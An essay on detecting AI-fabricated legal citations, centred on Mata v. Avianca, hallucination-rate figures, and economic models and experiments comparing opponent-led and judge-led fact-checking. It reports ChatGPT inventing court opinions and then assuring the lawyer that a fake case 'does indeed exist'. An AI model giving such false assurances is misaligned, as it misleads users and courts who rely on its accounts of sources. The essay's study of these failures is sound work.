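# When adversarial checking catches machine fabrication and when it fails

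## What machine fabrication is and how it can be caught

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate plausible text, some of which describes court cases, quotations or research findings that do not exist, often with names, dates and page numbers. Researchers usually call such output hallucination. To expose it, someone has to check whether what the text describes is real. In a trial, an opponent does this checking and gains if the other side's evidence is discredited. The main alternative is to use a neutral investigator. Courts are a good place to compare the two because people have been filing machine-made citations there since at least 2023 and judges record what happened.

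The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a metal serving cart that hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that limit. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal decisions, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine", and typed requests such as "show me more cases". The trial judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how ChatGPT supplied case names, citations and excerpts from opinions that no court had written.

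Peter LoDuca, a colleague who was allowed to practise in that court, signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited and filed it on 1 March. Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support Mata's argument. They listed seven by name and put the names in quotation marks to distinguish decisions that did not exist from real ones that Mata's side had cited badly. The judge ran his own search, also found cases missing, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies.

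On 25 April the lawyers filed what were supposedly excerpts from the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated them. They seem plausible for about a paragraph. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named three real appeals judges, one of them from the wrong court, and had a docket number from another case. It began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and changed, without explanation, into a complaint by an Anish Varghese who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It broke off without a conclusion, and several of the earlier decisions it cited did not exist either.

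Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases were bogus. By then six invented opinions were in the court's file. In June Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel said that if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply in March, "the record now would look quite different".

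### Fabrication, error, misrepresentation and forgery

Fabrication means presenting content as a real source, quotation, record or result when no such thing exists, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". The judge doubted parts of his story, but *Varghese* would be a fabrication even if all his testimony were true. The judge found that both lawyers acted in bad faith because LoDuca swore to papers he had not checked and Schwartz kept quiet about a case he had looked for and failed to find.

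An honest citation error has a real source behind it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran an AI citation checker on excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots to draft for them, and found more than ten typing mistakes by the human authors. Correcting one of these typos leads to a genuine decision, but no correction to the *Varghese* citation does.

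Misrepresentation means citing a real source for something it does not say. The fake *Varghese* opinion also did this repeatedly. For example, it cited *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about punishing lawyers for misconduct, for a point about bankruptcy.

Forgery is deliberate fabrication, usually with false marks of authenticity. A US statute makes it a crime to forge a federal judge's signature or a court's seal. Castel compared the case with one in which a lawyer circulated a court order with a magistrate judge's forged signature, which led his opponent to withdraw a pending application. ChatGPT's opinions carried no signature or seal, so the statute did not apply, though the judge thought the harm was similar. Intent affects how easily a fake can be caught, because a forger can choose a document that the other side will struggle to verify. A chatbot's inventions aren't chosen this way,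 and many are supposedly published court decisions, which are among the easiest things in law to look up.

### Five faults in a citation

An American case citation identifies a court decision and where to find it. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the names are the parties, and "997 F.2d 762" means volume 997 of a published series of decisions at page 762. The next number, 767, which lawyers call a pincite, is the page with the passage the writer relies on. The brackets give the court and the year. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right, and even if they are all right, the decision may not contain what the writer attributes to it.

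Liu and colleagues used real filings to sort the faults into five kinds. Four of the examples in the table come from court papers, but the researchers planted the wrong page number in a brief to test detection software.

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A self-represented litigant (a party with no lawyer) in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | A database lookup |
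| Mismatched case name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | A database lookup, if the checker compares the names |
| Incorrect pincite | The brief points to page 511 for a passage that it originally placed at page 514. | Opening the decision at that page |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a line about courts' power "to police themselves". The quoted line is not in the decision. | Searching the decision's full text |
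| Misrepresented content | A defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that plaintiffs must show the precise defamatory content and its origin. The decision does not address the point. | Reading the decision and understanding it |

A lookup is enough to check the top two rows, but the other three require reading the source itself. The lookup must confirm that the citation leads to the named case. *Varghese* was cited as 925 F.3d 1339, which is a real page in a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. A clerk who checked only that the citation led somewhere would have passed it. A clerk could also wrongly reject a genuine decision because it is missing from a free database.

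The five kinds do not match the definitions above one to one. A non-existent case is a fabrication, and so is an invented quotation, even when it is attributed to a real decision. Misrepresented content counts as misrepresentation. A wrong page number on its own is more likely to be a slip. A mismatched name could be any of these, so a checker has to find out whether the writer copied the wrong line or the case never existed.

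Errors that are harder to detect are generally more harmful. A made-up case has no weight once somebody points out that it does not exist. A real case with a false description passes a lookup and may persuade a busy judge, and Liu and colleagues consider this the fault most likely to distort the outcome of a case. Some misquotations, by contrast, change nothing of substance, such as those in their test set, which swap a word or two for synonyms.

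### How often models invent

The same researchers measured fabrication directly by giving 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default model for free users, and checking more than 8,000 case citations in the results. GPT-3.5, the oldest, got around 25% of its citations wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

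These are minimum figures. The count includes only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so an invented quotation from a real decision passes as correct.

Even a low error rate per citation can leave a substantial chance that a document contains an invented case. If a brief has 20 citations and each goes wrong independently, the chance of at least one invented case is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or about 22%, at an error rate of 1.23% per citation. At 6.57% it is about 74%. Newer models also put more citations into each document and draw them from more obscure cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark with more than 500 later citations, while for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. This may well make for better legal argument, but it leaves a checker with more to verify and less chance of recognising a case on sight. The researchers found over 1,000 court filings with invented citations,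 and the number keeps growing.

GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and there is no equivalent legal test of its successors to go by. What exists for late 2026 is a broader measure of guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions across business, health, law, science and other fields, and leaves the model free to admit that it does not know. Its hallucination rate is

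wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers and counts wrong answers as a share of the rest. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%, although it gave false answers to only a fifth of the questions. The rate measures what a model does when it does not know the answer, so it is not comparable with the citation percentages, which measure something different.

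Rates vary widely between models. In the October 2026 results, two Google models had the lowest, with Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at their highest effort setting. Yet only one model answered a larger share of questions correctly than Astra. Knowing a lot is a separate ability from knowing when not to answer. The benchmark's net score reflects both because it penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October results, at 68%, but its net score was 46, below Gemini 4 Carbon's 54.

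Low rates of guessing are therefore possible, at least on short factual questions. But people choose models for many reasons, including price and habit, and a court cannot control which one a litigant used, so somebody still has to check the result.

### Whose job it is to look

Legal systems differ in who checks the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, which is usual in the United States and England, opposing parties gather, present and attack the evidence, and a neutral judge decides mainly from what they bring. In theory, if one side's document is false, the other side has a strong reason to prove it.

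In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or an official under the judge, directs the search for evidence. French criminal justice is the standard example. In the most serious cases, an investigating judge questions witnesses, commissions expert reports and assembles a file before the trial begins. The parties can ask for particular inquiries, but the judge can investigate without a request.

Most real systems combine adversarial and investigative checking, as happened in *Mata*. Avianca's lawyers were the first to question the cases, as adversarial theory predicts an opponent will. The judge then acted much more like an investigator, searching for the cases, demanding copies, and questioning the lawyers under oath. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

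Rule 11, the American federal rule on improper filings, has a separate track for each approach. An opponent who wants the court to punish a false filing must first give its author 21 days to withdraw or correct it. If the author does neither, the court can impose a sanction for a statement that was merely unreasonable. A judge can also open the matter without waiting for the opponent, as happened in *Mata*. That route has no 21-day grace period, so the federal courts in New York require proof of bad faith. This requirement addresses an old worry about inquisitorial power, that a judge who looks for wrongdoing may end up, in the words of an earlier ruling that Castel quoted, "as accuser, fact finder and sentencing judge".

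### Four steps from a fake to its exposure

Under either procedure, exposure depends on a checker, meaning any person or AI system that could detect the fabrication: an opponent, a judge, a clerk, a second model set to criticise the first. A fabrication surfaces only if a checker looks, finds it, reports it and is believed. For a single checker, the chance of exposure is a product:

P(surfaces) = P(looks) × P(finds, if it looks) × P(reports, if it finds) × P(is believed, if it reports).

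Mata's own lawyers had already failed to complete the four steps by the time Avianca's lawyers did. LoDuca never looked up the citations. Schwartz searched for the *Varghese* citation and found nothing. He said he assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to access, which would be a failure at the second step. The judge placed the failure at the third step, because he thought Schwartz had good reason to suspect the truth but avoided confirming it and kept silent. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist", though his accounts of when and why he asked conflict. Asking ChatGPT had almost no chance of exposing the fake, because ChatGPT had produced it.

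Some illustrative numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose an opponent bothers to check the citations half the time. Suppose a check finds 85% of fabrications, the opponent reports 90% of what it finds, and the judge accepts 95% of correct reports. Then

0.5 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.36.

Almost two fabrications in three go unexposed, even though every step after the first works at least 85% of the time. Only the 0.85 is close to a measured value. The most thorough AI checker that Liu and colleagues tested had a recall of 84.4%, meaning it flagged that share of the faults planted in its test documents. The other three numbers are guesses, and the first, the chance that an opponent looks, matters most. A perfect detection tool would raise the overall chance of exposure only from 0.36 to 0.43, while an opponent who always looked, with the same imperfect tool, would raise it to 0.73.

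The steps also affect one another, which is why each probability after the first includes an "if". A lawyer who expects the judge to ignore a report of fabrication may not bother to make one, or even to look for fabrications. Whether people believe a checker depends on its precision, the share of its flags that are real fabrications. A tool that flags every citation in a brief has perfect recall but is useless, because the judge still has to look up every case.

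## The argument for letting an opponent check

Lawyers have long argued that the best person to look for a falsehood is the one it would hurt. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, called cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The legal historian John Langbein dismissed this claim as "nothing more than an article of faith". Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote both men in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* and note that Wigmore soon warned that a lawyer may "make the truth appear like falsehood".

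In steps, the argument runs:

1. The two sides in a dispute want opposite outcomes.
2. Each side gains by exposing the other's falsehoods.
3. Each side can find them.
4. The judge can recognise an exposure.
5. So falsehoods surface.

Under the first two premises, an opponent has a reason to look for fabrications and report them. The third is about whether the opponent can find them, and the fourth is about whether the opponent will be believed.

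### Where the premises can fail

In a dispute over money, every dollar that one side wins comes from the other. The litigants' interests are therefore completely opposed on the question the judge has to decide, and a fake that could change the award in one side's favor hurts the other. On other matters their interests may not conflict. Both may want a quick settlement, and neither may care about a falsehood that harms only outsiders, such as the judges whose names ChatGPT put on the opinions in *Mata*.

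An opponent may still leave the checking to somebody else. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied several informed people trying to influence one decision-maker. When disclosing verifiable facts costs money, each person may disclose less because the others might do it, and adding another informed person can leave the decision-maker worse off. An ordinary lawsuit mostly avoids this problem because the defendant has no co-defendants to rely on, but a defendant who expects the court to check every citation might not pay to check them.

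An opponent also gains by discrediting true evidence. The other side can reply, and a false accusation is sometimes easy to refute. A lawyer who wrongly says that a case does not exist will look foolish as soon as somebody produces it. Other accusations are harder to answer. Fluet and Lanzi's model, described below, measures how much the right of reply matters.

Whether an opponent can find a falsehood depends on whether they can get the evidence. If a plaintiff invents a private conversation, the defendant may have no way to disprove it. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) also points out that individual wealth limits how much the parties can investigate under the adversarial procedure. Invented case law is close to the best example for the argument, because court decisions are public. Avianca's lawyers needed nothing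 from Mata's side to discover that *Varghese* was missing.

The judge's ability to recognise an exposure is the subject of a model by Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*. A court has to choose between two readings of the same evidence, one from each side. If it can always tell which reading fits better, exaggeration fails, because the other side can win with a slightly more accurate reading. Both sides end up proposing the best one. If the court makes mistakes, the plaintiff wins with probability

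L_P^λ ÷ (L_P^λ + L_D^λ),

where L_P and L_D measure how well the plaintiff's and defendant's readings fit, and λ measures how sharply the court can tell them apart. Suppose the plaintiff's reading fits four times as well. The plaintiff then wins 98% of the time if λ is 3, 80% if it is 1, and only half the time if it is 0. Because a poor reading sometimes wins, both sides exaggerate, and the court's decisions lean towards whoever has the more extreme and less likely reading. This bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing the two or as evidence accumulates.

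The fourth premise is therefore stronger for invented cases than for misrepresented ones, because a database lookup can show whether a case exists, but a judge has to read the case to recognise that it has been misrepresented.

### How competition can help a naive judge

Economists have modeled this argument, and the early models assume that parties can hide evidence but cannot invent it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision.

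A sophisticated judge may not need competition. Suppose the judge knows that a plaintiff holds a genuine report on the damages, and that the figure in it is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100,000. If the judge took silence to mean the average, $50,000, every plaintiff with a higher figure would produce the report. Silence would then mean a figure below $50,000, or $25,000 on average, so every plaintiff with a figure above $25,000 would produce the report too. The reasoning continues until silence means a figure of zero. Economists call this unravelling. It requires a judge who knows what the plaintiff could have shown and why the plaintiff might hide it.

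A naive judge, who believes whatever documents appear and draws no conclusion from missing ones, can still reach the right answer if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the correct award is $50,000 and both sides can prove it for free. The defendant will produce the proof if the judge is heading for $70,000, and the plaintiff will if the judge is heading for $30,000. The correct award is the only one at which neither side has a reason to produce it. The judge only needs to read what the parties hand over, not understand their strategies. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect a naive judge when the parties' interests are not opposed in this way.

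In that example both sides know the whole truth. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, considered parties who have to pay for evidence and then show only what helps them. Their jury is prejudiced and mistakes this selection for a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

A simple example shows how this surprising result can happen. Suppose three-quarters of the people who saw an accident would support the plaintiff, and each interview costs $1,000. On average, the plaintiff has to interview 1.33 people to find a helpful witness, at a cost of $1,333, while the defendant has to interview four, for $4,000. There is $64,000 at stake, and the jury awards the plaintiff a share equal to the plaintiff's share of the witnesses.

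Each side adds witnesses until another one would cost more than it brings in. The plaintiff stops at nine and the defendant at three, so the jury awards 75%, the true proportion. If the jury starts out biased toward the defendant, as though it had already heard two defence witnesses, the defendant saves money by calling only one and the award is the same. The correction fails if the bias is worth more than three witnesses, because the defendant then calls nobody and the plaintiff does not find it worth paying to undo the whole bias.

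A neutral investigator could have interviewed a random sample in the first place. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared the two methods as ways of estimating an unknown quantity. The adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable item each side produces, while the inquisitorial court takes an average. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and neither method is always better.

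### What silence can tell a judge

Shin (1996) reached a stronger conclusion in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, that letting the parties make their cases works better than relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even when the arbitrator knows as much, on average, as they do. This is because improvements in a party's information bring increasing returns, while improvements in the arbitrator's do not.

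A simplified example with a hundred disputes shows where these returns can come from. The plaintiff is right in 50 and the defendant in the other 50. Plaintiffs who are right have a document that proves it 80% of the time, while defendants who are right have one 40% of the time. Nobody can forge a document. A neutral investigator would find the truth in 60% of disputes, the average of the two rates.

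The investigator solves 60 disputes and has to guess in the other 40, getting half of them wrong. That makes 20 mistakes.

When the parties present their own evidence, plaintiffs prove 40 claims and defendants disprove 20. Nobody produces evidence in the remaining 40 disputes. Plaintiffs in the right usually have proof, so a plaintiff's silence suggests that the defendant is in the right. That is the case in 30 of these disputes, while the plaintiff is in the right in 10. The judge finds for the defendant in all 40 and makes 10 mistakes, half as many as the investigator.

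The judge can learn from whether a party produces evidence or stays silent. If plaintiffs in the right had proof only 20% of the time, the judge would make 30 mistakes, and would still make 30 if they had it 40% of the time. Beyond 40%, every ten-point increase prevents five mistakes, because a plaintiff's silence now counts against them. For the investigator, every ten-point increase prevents five mistakes even below 40%. The advantage in this example depends on one side being better informed. If both sides had proof 60% of the time, silence would reveal nothing about who was right, and the adversarial judge would also make 20 mistakes.

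### Paying people to search

In the hundred disputes, the chance of finding evidence is fixed. In practice, it depends on how hard people look. Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that two people paid to take sides may search harder than one neutral investigator.

Their argument depends on what an employer can reward. Suppose there might be evidence for either side of a question. Searching for one side's evidence costs $10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, regardless of what the other search finds. If only one search succeeds, the decision favors that side. If neither succeeds, or if both succeed and the findings cancel out, nothing changes. The employer cannot see how hard anyone worked and can only base a bonus on the decision.

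A neutral investigator on fixed pay has no financial reason to search, so the employer offers a bonus if the decision changes something. One search gives a 30% chance of earning the bonus, and a second raises that only to 42%, because it may turn up evidence that cancels out the first finding. For the extra 12 percentage points to be worth $10,000, the bonus has to be about $83,300, and the employer pays $35,000 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be large enough. The investigator might also find evidence for both sides and hide one side's to secure the bonus.

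Advocates do not face this conflict. Each looks for evidence for one side and earns a bonus if that side wins. When both search, each side wins 21% of the time, so a bonus of about $47,600 is enough to make each search worthwhile. The employer expects to pay each advocate $10,000, or $20,000 for the same two searches.

This comparison leaves out professional pride, supervision and the other reasons investigators do their jobs. But the result does not depend entirely on tying pay to decisions. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to contracts that also tie pay to the information provided, and finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

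### What cross-examination adds

In the models above, neither side can attack the other's evidence. Fluet and Lanzi added a stage for this, again assuming that parties can hide evidence but not forge it.

In the paper's main example, there is always one piece of evidence, which points to the truth 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a second piece, which is conclusive. Plaintiff and defendant each decide how much to spend on searching, and a successful search finds all the existing evidence. A plaintiff who finds a helpful first piece and a damaging second one shows only the first. If the defendant has found nothing, the judge cannot tell whether the plaintiff is hiding something. The defendant's lawyer can then question the plaintiff to suggest that the plaintiff is hiding evidence.

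| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails questioning | Plaintiff hiding evidence fails questioning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination, then questions from the plaintiff's own lawyer | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

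Cross-examination on its own makes decisions worse, although it catches most plaintiffs who are hiding something. The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail whether or not the plaintiff is honest, and so chooses questions that trip up as many plaintiffs as possible while leaving the judge willing to rule for the defendant when a plaintiff fails. The lawyer's best choice is questions so harsh that, after a failure, the judge thinks the two sides equally likely to be right. Ruling for the defendant is then no more accurate than ruling for the plaintiff, and the questioning causes as many wrong verdicts for defendants as it prevents for plaintiffs.

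Accuracy falls because both sides search less for evidence before the trial. Defendants search much less because they can trip up the plaintiff instead, and plaintiffs search less because they are less likely to win with what they find.

Letting the plaintiff's lawyer ask further questions, known as redirect examination, fixes most of this problem. The plaintiff's lawyer can now follow up on an unfair question and show how little the answer meant, so the defendant's lawyer sticks to questions that separate honest plaintiffs from dishonest ones. The share of honest plaintiffs who fail drops from 44% to under 5%. The judge learns as much as from neutral questioning that draws on the same set of questions, so adversarial questioning has no advantage over a judge who is able and willing to ask them.

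Cross-examination does not always help, even when followed by redirect. Fluet and Lanzi tried another set of possible questions, whose answers more often suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something. Accuracy was 76.8% with no questioning, 71.7% with cross-examination alone, and 76.0% with redirect added. A judge who could see all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time.

When an opponent checks citations, the danger to honest parties depends on the accusation. An opponent can't easily make a real case look fake, because anyone can repeat the database search. Accusing a lawyer of misreading a real case is much more like the questioning in the model, and the accused lawyer then needs a chance to reply.

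### When evidence can be invented

*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) drops the assumption that everything a party shows is genuine. In its model, both parties know the correct damages, while the judge knows only the average and spread of damages in such cases. Each party can testify at a fixed cost or stay silent.

When testimony is honest, the plaintiff speaks only if the correct amount exceeds the average by more than the cost of testifying, and the defendant only if it falls short by more than that cost. If neither speaks, the judge can infer that the correct amount is close to the average and awards the average.

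They then let the parties exaggerate, at a cost of κ times the square of the exaggeration. If the judge expects a certain amount of exaggeration and subtracts it, claiming another dollar still brings in another dollar, so the plaintiff exaggerates until the next dollar of exaggeration also costs a dollar. The plaintiff therefore claims 1/(2κ) more than the truth and spends 1/(4κ) doing so. With amounts in thousands of dollars, a plaintiff exaggerates by $1,000 and spends $500 when κ is 0.5, but exaggerates by $10,000 and spends $5,000 when κ is 0.05. More money is wasted when κ is smaller, because faking is cheaper. Under the adversarial procedure, these figures are upper limits, which parties approach when the truth is far from the average.

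Whenever somebody testifies, the judge works out the truth by using arithmetic to correct the exaggerated claim. The opponent plays no part in this correction, and the two parties never testify together under the adversarial procedure.

Under the inquisitorial procedure in this model, the judge decides whom to hear and can order both sides to testify. Each then exaggerates half as much because its claim has only half the influence on the award. *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, a companion paper by Emons and Fluet, also found that parties distort less when both testify. In the 2011 version of the main paper, the inquisitorial procedure is usually better if accuracy matters very little or a great deal, and the adversarial one is better in between. But the inquisitorial procedure is better however much accuracy matters if faking is cheap enough to cause heavy spending, the judge starts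 out very uncertain, and the fixed cost of testifying is low.

The version in Emons and Fluet (2009) lacks this last result and the comparison with honest testimony. It fixes κ at 0.5 and gives only sufficient conditions for one procedure to beat the other. The abstract of the journal version, Emons and Fluet (2020), repeats the finding that the parties never testify together and that whoever does testify distorts the evidence.

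The judge's arithmetic works only if bigger lies are harder to produce and the judge knows how much harder. But a chatbot can invent a perfect precedent as easily as a weak one, and a judge often cannot tell who used a chatbot. Evidence that people can fake may still be useful if it is harder to produce for those who have behaved badly, as in Sanchirico's model in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*. It stops being useful when everybody can produce it with the same small effort.

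Suppose each of the hundred disputes is worth $100,000, plaintiffs know whether they are in the right, and plaintiffs without a document can buy a fake that the judge cannot distinguish from a real one. A defendant's genuine proof still defeats the fake. A plaintiff in the wrong has a 60% chance of facing no such proof, so the fake is worth $60,000 to that plaintiff. It is worth $100,000 to a plaintiff in the right who has lost the real document.

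If fakes cost $80,000, only plaintiffs in the right buy them. The judge can then conclude that any plaintiff who produces no document is in the wrong, and makes no mistakes. If fakes cost $100, every plaintiff without a genuine document buys a fake. All hundred plaintiffs now produce a document, and defendants can disprove only 20 of the claims. Of the 80 remaining documents, 40 are genuine, 10 are fakes from plaintiffs in the right and 30 are fakes from plaintiffs in the wrong. The judge still does best to believe them, but makes 30 mistakes, up from 10 before faking was possible.

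The judge would do just as well to ignore the plaintiffs' documents. A plaintiff's silence no longer helps the judge either, because no plaintiff is ever silent. The neutral investigator, who makes 20 mistakes, now does better than the adversarial judge, provided the fakes do not fool the investigator too.

Cheap fakes also undo the other arguments for competition. In the accident example, the jury reached the right answer because helpful witnesses were three times as expensive for the defendant to find. If either side can invent a witness statement for $1,000, each produces 16 and the jury awards 50%, whatever happened. At $100 per statement, each side produces 160, which also leaves far more to check. A court that relies on each side's best item is especially vulnerable to fakes, because one extreme fake can replace a party's best genuine evidence but has much less effect on an average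 of many items.

Paid advocates have a similar problem. The $47,600 bonus is just enough to make an honest search worth its cost, but an advocate also receives it for a successful fake. If the rival is honest, an advocate who invents evidence without searching can expect to make about $33,300, while one who searches honestly can expect only to break even.

An opponent who exposes fakes can restore some of the accuracy the judge has lost. Suppose that in the hundred disputes defendants expose a share d of the fakes, and the judge treats plaintiffs caught this way like those with no document. The judge then makes 30 − 20d mistakes. If defendants expose 36% of the fakes, as in the earlier illustration of an opponent who checks half the time, the judge makes about 23 mistakes. Defendants have to expose more than half of the fakes to bring the number below the investigator's 20, unless the risk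 of exposure also deters some plaintiffs from filing them.

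## Experiments comparing party-led and judge-led fact-finding

Economic models show how litigants and judges would behave if they calculated as carefully as the models assume. Since the early 1970s, researchers have studied how people actually behave by having participants, usually students, play lawyers, judges, witnesses or jurors in made-up disputes.

Researchers have used these experiments to study three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose a buyer sues the seller of a used van because its brakes failed. The seller is hiding a written warning about the brakes that a garage gave him before the sale, and he shows the court a fake service record. A good procedure would reveal the warning, expose the service record as a fake, and lead to the right verdict.

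A procedure can succeed at one of these outcomes and fail at another. The judge might believe the service record and still rule for the buyer because of the garage's warning. Or the buyer might prove that the record is fake but lose anyway because the warning was never disclosed. Exposing fakes is the outcome that matters most for machine fabrication, but few of the experiments measured it directly.

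### Who holds a clue

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared procedures controlled by the parties with procedures controlled by the judge, in experiments run over several years. They measured how often hidden facts came out and how often the decision was accurate. Neither procedure was better overall, because the results depended on who knew what.

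Under a "private" information structure, only the party that a fact would hurt knows about it. In the van dispute, the seller has the garage's warning and the buyer doesn't know it exists. Under a "correlated" structure, the other side has a clue. The buyer might have found a receipt from the garage in the glove compartment, dated a week before the sale. The receipt doesn't show what the mechanic found, but the buyer can ask about the visit.

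The inquisitorial procedure did better when information was private, and the adversarial procedure did better when it was correlated. This is probably because a clue changes who is best placed to ask questions. A buyer without a clue doesn't know what to ask, and a vague question may draw an answer that helps the seller. A judge has no case to damage and can ask the seller whether anybody inspected the van. A judge might not see why the receipt matters, but a buyer who has it knows what to ask, cares more about the answer than the judge does, and will keep pressing if the seller is evasive.

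A citation in a legal brief resembles the correlated case, because the opponent can see exactly what to look up. When a company invents a test result and keeps the laboratory's files to itself, the situation is closer to the private case, and a judge who can demand the files may do better than an opponent who does not know what to ask for. Applying the finding to fabrication goes a step beyond the experiments, which concerned true facts that somebody wanted to hide.

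### When the decisive fact stays hidden

In Shin's model, the adversarial judge has an advantage because a party's silence is informative. Block and Parker tested this using the cases in their experiments where the decisive fact never came out (*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, 2000; later published as *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, 2004). The people deciding those cases did not reason as Shin's model requires, and those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the money equally.

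A judge who splits the money equally when neither side has proof can lose all the benefit of drawing inferences from a party's silence. In the hundred disputes used to illustrate Shin's argument, each worth $100,000, neither side has proof in 40. The defendant is in the right in 30 of these and the plaintiff in 10. A judge who interprets the plaintiffs' silence correctly awards everything to the defendants, which sends $1 million to the wrong people. A judge who splits the money sends $50,000 to the wrong party 40 times, or $2 million in all. The neutral investigator's 20 wrong guesses also misdirect $2 million, so the adversarial judge who splits the money does no better.

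People also misread silence outside the courtroom. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which one player knows a number and can either reveal it or say nothing. That player gains if the other guesses high. Players who were shown nothing tended to guess too high, even though anyone with a high number had good reason to reveal it. A judge who makes the same mistake will be too generous to a lawyer who cites a case and then can't produce a copy.

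### Do partisans search harder?

Dewatripont and Tirole argued that people paid to take sides may search harder than a neutral investigator. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had already tested the idea on 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a criminal case about whether a man named Adams had used more force than self-defence allowed. Adams and his friend Zemp had met in a tavern to talk about their gambling. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

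The students investigated by buying facts from the experimenter in five rounds. They paid in points, which they believed would affect how much money they took home, and each extra fact cost more than the last. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a verdict for their client. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and made clear that the verdict would not affect their pay. They also told each student whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral, and controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts the student bought were favorable.

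| Share of facts favoring the lawyer's side | Average number bought by neutral lawyers | Average number bought by partisan lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Partisans bought about 28% more facts than neutral lawyers when the evidence was against them, but did not search harder when it was balanced or in their favor. Lind and colleagues suggested that neutral lawyers stopped once they felt sure what had happened, while partisans stopped once they thought they had enough to win.

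The extra searching did not give the judge more information. When the evidence was lopsided, a pair of partisans presented 18.1 different facts on average and a pair of neutral lawyers presented 19.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The partisans held back nearly everything that hurt their own side.

Partisan lawyers shifted the balance of the evidence toward the weaker side. When 25% of the facts favored one side, a pair of neutral lawyers passed on roughly that proportion, but a pair of partisans gave the judge a mix in which about 36% favored that side. The difference in how many facts each partisan bought explains nearly all of this shift. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 6.9 of them helpful, while the one with the stronger case bought 17, about 12.8 of them helpful. If both present only their helpful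 facts, the weaker side supplies 6.9 out of 19.6, or 35%.

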